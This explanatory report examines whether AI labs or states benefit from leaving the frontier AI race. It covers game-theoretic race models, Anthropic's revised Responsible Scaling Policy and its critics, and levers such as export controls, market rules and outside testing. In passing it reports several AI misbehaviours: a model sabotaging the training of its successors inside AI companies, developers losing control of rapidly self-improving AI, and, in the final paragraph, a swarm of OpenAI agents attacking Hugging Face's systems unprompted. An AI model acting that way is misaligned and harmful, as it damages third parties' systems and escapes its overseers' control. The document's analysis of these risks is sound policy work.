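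Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much two AI labs would slow down if a third did, using an illustrative race. Each lab starts out using half of its computing power for research to make its AI more capable. At that pace, the most dangerous stage of development takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent probability of catastrophe, a figure that Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. If one lab cuts its research to 0.06 percent of its computing power, the other two cut theirs only to 35 percent, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. It falls to 6 percent if all three labs cut their research to 0.06 percent.

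Gan uses the logistic form, but with arrival dates in place of efforts, so a lab's chance of winning the prize depends on how many months it finishes behind the others. The restrained lab finishes after 69 months and its rivals after about 20, which leaves it with a 1.3 percent chance. A lab that survives has some value even without the prize, and winning makes it worth four times as much, so W is 0.75. The lab's restraint makes everyone safer, but Gan's formulas imply that it lowers the lab's own expected payoff by about a fifth.

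The logistic form usually leaves an abstainer some chance of winning, but in Gan's model a lab that did no research would never finish, so its chance would be zero. When research is a very small share of computing power, Gan's formula behaves almost exactly like the ratio form with m at about 0.65. A published model can therefore use the logistic form and still leave a party that stops with no share.

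Rivals may even speed up when one lab cuts back slightly. Gan finds that they slow down if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times what a surviving lab is worth without it, where N is the number of labs. With two labs, the threshold is zero, so the rival always slows down. The threshold is three times with three labs and eight times with four. Gan's baseline has three labs and a prize worth exactly three times as much, so small cuts by one lab have no effect on the others.

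### When a leader stops

The leader may have more reason to stop than its followers do. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026) models a race between two firms without a contest success function. Either firm can change its speed at any time, and a firm that pauses keeps the capability it has. Each firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's, so a firm that stops for good loses profit gradually as its rival advances.

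The danger depends on how far the more capable firm has moved ahead of a safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research and advances at a constant speed. A pause by the leader therefore gives safety research time to catch up, at least until the rival draws level, while a pause by the follower does not change the danger.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, of racing and restraint, firms can sustain only racing when the risk is low and can sustain either when it is intermediate. In one example with intermediate risk, a leader gets 0.3448 by racing throughout and 0.3396 by slowing down until its rival catches up and then racing. The leader would do better with restraint if the rival would also slow down after catching up. When the risk is high enough, the leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, because the period of safety is worth more than the lost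 lead.

These results assume that each firm can see the other's progress. If a firm can keep a new model secret before releasing it, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds. At intermediate levels of risk, restraint then lasts only if the delay between development and release is short.

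## What influence does a lab or state keep outside the race?

A country that builds no advanced AI has no chance of winning the race, but its hospitals may still use the winner's AI, and its regulators may affect how carefully the winner works. An abstainer can keep up to three things: a chance of winning, a share of the benefits, and a say in how safely the winner acts. A contest success function covers at most the first two. It has no term for a regulator who can block a dangerous product or a supplier who can refuse to sell chips.

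Influence over the safety of the winner's AI may be worth far more than a chance of winning. In the race model by Roussel and colleagues, suppose that the winner's AI has an 85 percent chance of being safe, that W is 0.7, and that a catastrophe is ten times as bad as a safe win is good. For a party with no chance of winning, a one-point increase in the chance that the winner's AI is safe is then worth as much as a 17-point increase in its own chance of winning. If A and B each have a 50 percent chance of winning, A would gain by giving up its whole chance if this raised the chance that B's AI is safe from 85 to 88 percent.

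With the same numbers, leaving the race would be a mistake if A could raise its rivals' safety by three points only while competing with them. So the choice depends on whether a lab has more influence over its rivals inside the race or outside it.

### The case for staying at the frontier

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has argued for staying in the race. Earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks, implied that the company would pause development if it could not make its models safe enough. Version 3.0, of February 2026, dropped that promise. In *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. One executive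 told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model, roughly one that could do or greatly speed up the work of a top research team, in two situations. If it has a significant lead, it will delay until it can show that catastrophic risk is contained or until it loses the lead. It will also delay if all its close competitors have strong safety measures and it has not yet matched them. Anthropic gives up relatively little by waiting in either case, because nobody is close behind or because its rivals are careful too. It makes no such promise for a close race against a careless rival, the most dangerous situation. It said in February that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough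 to prepare for.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, adds in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that a lab could pause without persuading anyone. In May 2025, Anthropic tightened its safeguards because it could no longer show that its models were unlikely to help novices make chemical or biological weapons. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects AI companies to spend a long time unable to prove either safety or danger. He thinks outsiders would mostly see a lab that paused then as raising a false alarm, but he accepts that pausing alone to warn others could one day be the best option.

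Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, give more weight to the alarm. They argue that a pause could have prompted governments to act, because the sacrifice involved would have made it a credible signal. They think a report that admits to unacceptable risk will not have the same effect if the company releases the model anyway. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, since a footnote in the old policy let it relax its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones. They agree that one company cannot solve the problem alone, and conclude that Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

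Some commenters on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong objected that Karnofsky treats political will as something a company cannot influence. A leading developer could create some of it by telling the public that a pause is possible and desirable. Another commenter pointed out that Anthropic's leaders have a large financial interest in staying in business. That interest is a reason to look for evidence from other sources, though it does not make their argument wrong.

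### Do rivals copy a leading lab?

The best evidence for influence from inside the race is that other companies have copied Anthropic. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of Anthropic's first one in 2023, as Anthropic (2026) notes. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have done so and note that these policies became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

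Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls this a race to the top. In one example he gives, he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. Once a few have done so, he says, the other companies nearly always take more interest in those practices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that a company can do this from second place, as Amodei admits. Mowshowitz also objects that by racing to build superintelligence, Anthropic draws its rivals into that race.

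The recruiting story supports staying near the front, since few top researchers would turn down OpenAI for a company without good models. But outsiders helped to invent the policies that other developers copied. Karnofsky developed and pitched the idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems and does not compete to build them. METR's influence still depended on at least one major developer in the race being willing to adopt the idea first.

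Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use Anthropic's new policy as an excuse to weaken their own promises without publishing the extra safety reports that Anthropic now requires of itself. If they do, that would also be evidence of a leading lab's influence.

### The argument for states

The argument for states is more about power than about safety standards. In a passage quoted by Roussel and colleagues, the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, warned that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It cited Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced a plan for superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports the same fear among American labs and policymakers. Amodei shares it, and writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026)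 that not building AI may leave it to authoritarian powers.

Alibaba's plans are good evidence that an American pause would not stop Chinese development, but they do not show how much the United States would lose by falling behind, which depends on what the winner can do to everyone else.

### How decisive is a lead?

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute that the winner would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate the world. They imagine AI advancing through numbered levels. A country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but may not dominate one at level 29. A lead would have to be large to be decisive, and they give several reasons why a large lead is hard to keep.

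Catching up may be easier than pushing forward. A follower can train its own model on the answers of a better one (distillation), or steal the better model. On a common five-level security scale, AI companies are at level 2 or 3, and only level 5 would stop the best-resourced states. A rival that feared domination might also sabotage the leader's data centres. Even with superior AI, a country would need time to build weapons, and military strength still depends largely on having many of them.

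A supporter of racing can reply that AI may soon speed up AI research, turning a lead of a few months into a huge one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that developers are more likely to lose control of AI that improves so fast, and a country that has lost control of its AI does not dominate anyone. This is a good reason not to want such a race, but it does not reassure a country whose rival might keep control.

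Most of these reasons also help a close follower much more than an abstainer. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that stealing a model is of little use without the computers to run it and the engineers to improve it. A country that stays at level 1 will eventually face a rival at level 30. Their argument is therefore some reassurance for a party that is somewhat behind, but little for one that invests nothing.

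### Does racing help safety research?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing leaves less time for safety research. They are replying to supporters of racing, who say that safety researchers need the most advanced models, both to study and to use as assistants. If a race doubles the pace of development, researchers have each generation of models for half as long before a more dangerous one replaces it, and lawmakers cannot double their pace to keep up.

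They also argue that much safety research is useful only if someone can stop development. A test may show that a model is too dangerous to release, but if the developer cannot delay, the test changes nothing. Anthropic's best reply is that a lab with no advanced models will have even less effect on what happens after such a test. This reply is weaker if outside researchers can study the models of companies that are still racing. Safety research requires access to advanced models, but there are less expensive ways to get it than building one.

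Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not claim that a party should stop alone regardless of what its rival does. At one stage of their argument, A's payoffs are as follows.

| | B does not race | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A does not race | 3 | 0 |
| A races | 3 | 1 |

If B's behaviour is fixed, A never does worse by racing, and it does better if B races. Stopping is better for A only if it makes B less likely to race, and with these numbers it has to cut that probability by more than a third, for example from 60 percent to below 40. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of the payoffs matters, so the exact fraction means little. But the table shows how much their case depends on B responding to A's choice. They expect B to respond, partly because they do not think the United States and China are in a full race yet. They take no position on what A should do if B is certain to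 race.

### Copying what others build

A party outside the race can share in the benefits by using what others have built. The easiest way is to pay for access. It can also download an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the numbers that determine its behaviour so that anyone with suitable computers can run it. In the race models, such diffusion lowers the winner's advantage W.

The influence an abstainer keeps through open-weight models depends on other people's investment. Suppose the best open-weight models are always a year behind the best private ones. An abstainer then gets every advance a year late and pays only to run the models. If the leaders stop investing, the abstainer catches up with them after a year and then stops advancing too. If the developers of open-weight models keep their next ones private, the abstainer stops advancing at once.

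Leaders can also make copying harder. Amodei supports stronger protection against model theft and measures against unauthorised distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* (2026). But protection against theft may be slow to arrive. Anthropic cites a report by the research institute RAND, which found that the highest standard of security is not currently possible.

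Copying models gives an abstainer almost no say in safety. A country that downloads a model can test and adapt it, but has no influence over how the developer trains the next one. As models spread, more people can also remove their safeguards, and a developer cannot recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. An abstainer may therefore gain a larger share of the benefits while facing greater risk.

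### Access to a market

A state with many customers can set conditions for selling to them. The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that sells general-purpose AI models there, wherever it is based. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to enforce these rules. It can demand information, evaluate a model, and order a company to restrict it or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

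Europe doesn't need to build a leading model to have any of these powers. They depend on how much a company would lose by leaving. If a company earns a fifth of its revenue in Europe, it will put up with costly rules to stay, but if it earns a fiftieth, it may leave. If the company left, Europe would also lose access to its model, so using its strongest power would mean giving up some of its share of the benefits in return for a say in safety.

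Such laws already affect what companies publish. Anthropic has written a separate compliance framework to meet legal requirements like those in Europe and California. This is modest evidence of influence, since a company can describe its risks without reducing them. Sales rules also have less effect on models that a company uses only internally. Anthropic expects the near-term risk of AI sabotaging important work to be greatest inside AI companies, where a model might interfere with the training of its successors.

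### Control of supplies

The Netherlands has a different kind of leverage. It has no leading AI lab, but it can slow down one of the main competitors. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that chipmakers use to print the most advanced chips. From 2019, under American pressure, the Dutch government withheld the licence ASML needed to ship one to China.

The Netherlands counts as investing nothing only if we leave out chipmaking, since ASML spent decades and billions of euros on its machines. The American pressure also suggests that a small country may not be free to use its leverage as it likes. If the Netherlands threatened to cut off American chipmakers' supplies until American labs became more careful, it would be confronting an ally it relies on for defence.

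Export controls also affect who can race more than how safely anyone races. Amodei wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China so that American companies can slow down without losing their lead. If this works, the leader can be more careful, but China may respond by spending more on its own chip industry. Controls on today's equipment will also matter less as Chinese firms develop substitutes and researchers find ways to train models with less computing power.

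### Testing from outside

An outsider can influence safety most directly by testing other developers' models. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models from several companies, some before release. It can find dangers that a company has missed or has an interest in playing down. It needs skilled staff and access to the models, but this costs far less than building them.

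But the companies decide how much access to give. Anthropic's policy requires outside review of its risk reports only in certain circumstances, and Williams and Freund complain that the company still largely evaluates itself. Anthropic does promise that reviewers can publish criticisms of the report and of the company's conduct.

Amodei proposed in September 2026 that every leading company should give a permanent team of outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. The evaluators would check training as well as finished models, and report incidents. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* (2026) reports that Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others, and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said OpenAI would do the same.

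An evaluator who finds a serious danger needs someone else to act on it. A government that can block the model can use the finding to stop a release, but if the company is free to ignore it, the evaluator can only inform and embarrass the company. Testing therefore gives a state much more influence if it also controls a market or a vital supply. A small state that controls neither may have to rely on a larger one to act.

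### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in 2026. The pauses were short and partial, and both companies kept their models and staff. The pauses are therefore evidence about slowing down, but provide very little evidence about a lab that leaves the race.

A short pause probably reduces a party's chance of winning only slightly. In the earlier example, a rival's stock triples every year. Under the ratio form with m = 1, a party that was level with this rival and stopped for two weeks would still have a 48.9 percent chance of winning. A loss of about one percentage point is far too small to detect in the results of a single race.

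Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had obviously lost its position by September, when Alberto Romero wrote in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (2026) that the two companies dominated progress at the frontier. But both had paused, so neither gave the other much chance to gain ground. Amodei also says that Anthropic has at times given up substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission. If so, a leading lab can survive some restraint, although this is the company's own account and doesn't quantify what it gave up.

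A pause may not remove the danger that prompted it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader's existing AI models remain dangerous while it pauses. If safety research needs a year to catch up, a two-week pause removes little of the risk, though it avoids adding more.

### Have rivals followed?

By September 2026, Amodei was calling for the whole industry to slow down. Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed. Fudenberg and Koh report that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter urging the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down.

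The companies agreed more in their statements than in their actions. OpenAI matched the promise to admit evaluators, but a company can keep that promise and still continue at full speed. Musk said research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would reduce misuse by customers, but the companies would still have the most advanced models, and rivals would find it harder to tell how far ahead anyone was.

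Governments were less receptive. Romero reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development. That reaction is unsurprising because Amodei supports chip controls, and Chinese leaders have little reason to see restraint in a plan meant to keep them behind. Anthropic has said that a meaningful pause would require several leading labs in several countries to agree, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (2026).

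The industry's change of tone is also relevant to Karnofsky's fear of crying wolf. In February, he expected clear evidence of danger to be a long way off, but in September Amodei could point to a swarm of OpenAI's agents that had attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being told to. This accident at one lab made caution easier to argue for, and a lab that pauses after such an event is less likely to look alarmist. Outsiders can use the same evidence without having built the AI that caused the accident, if the company or an independent investigator makes it public.
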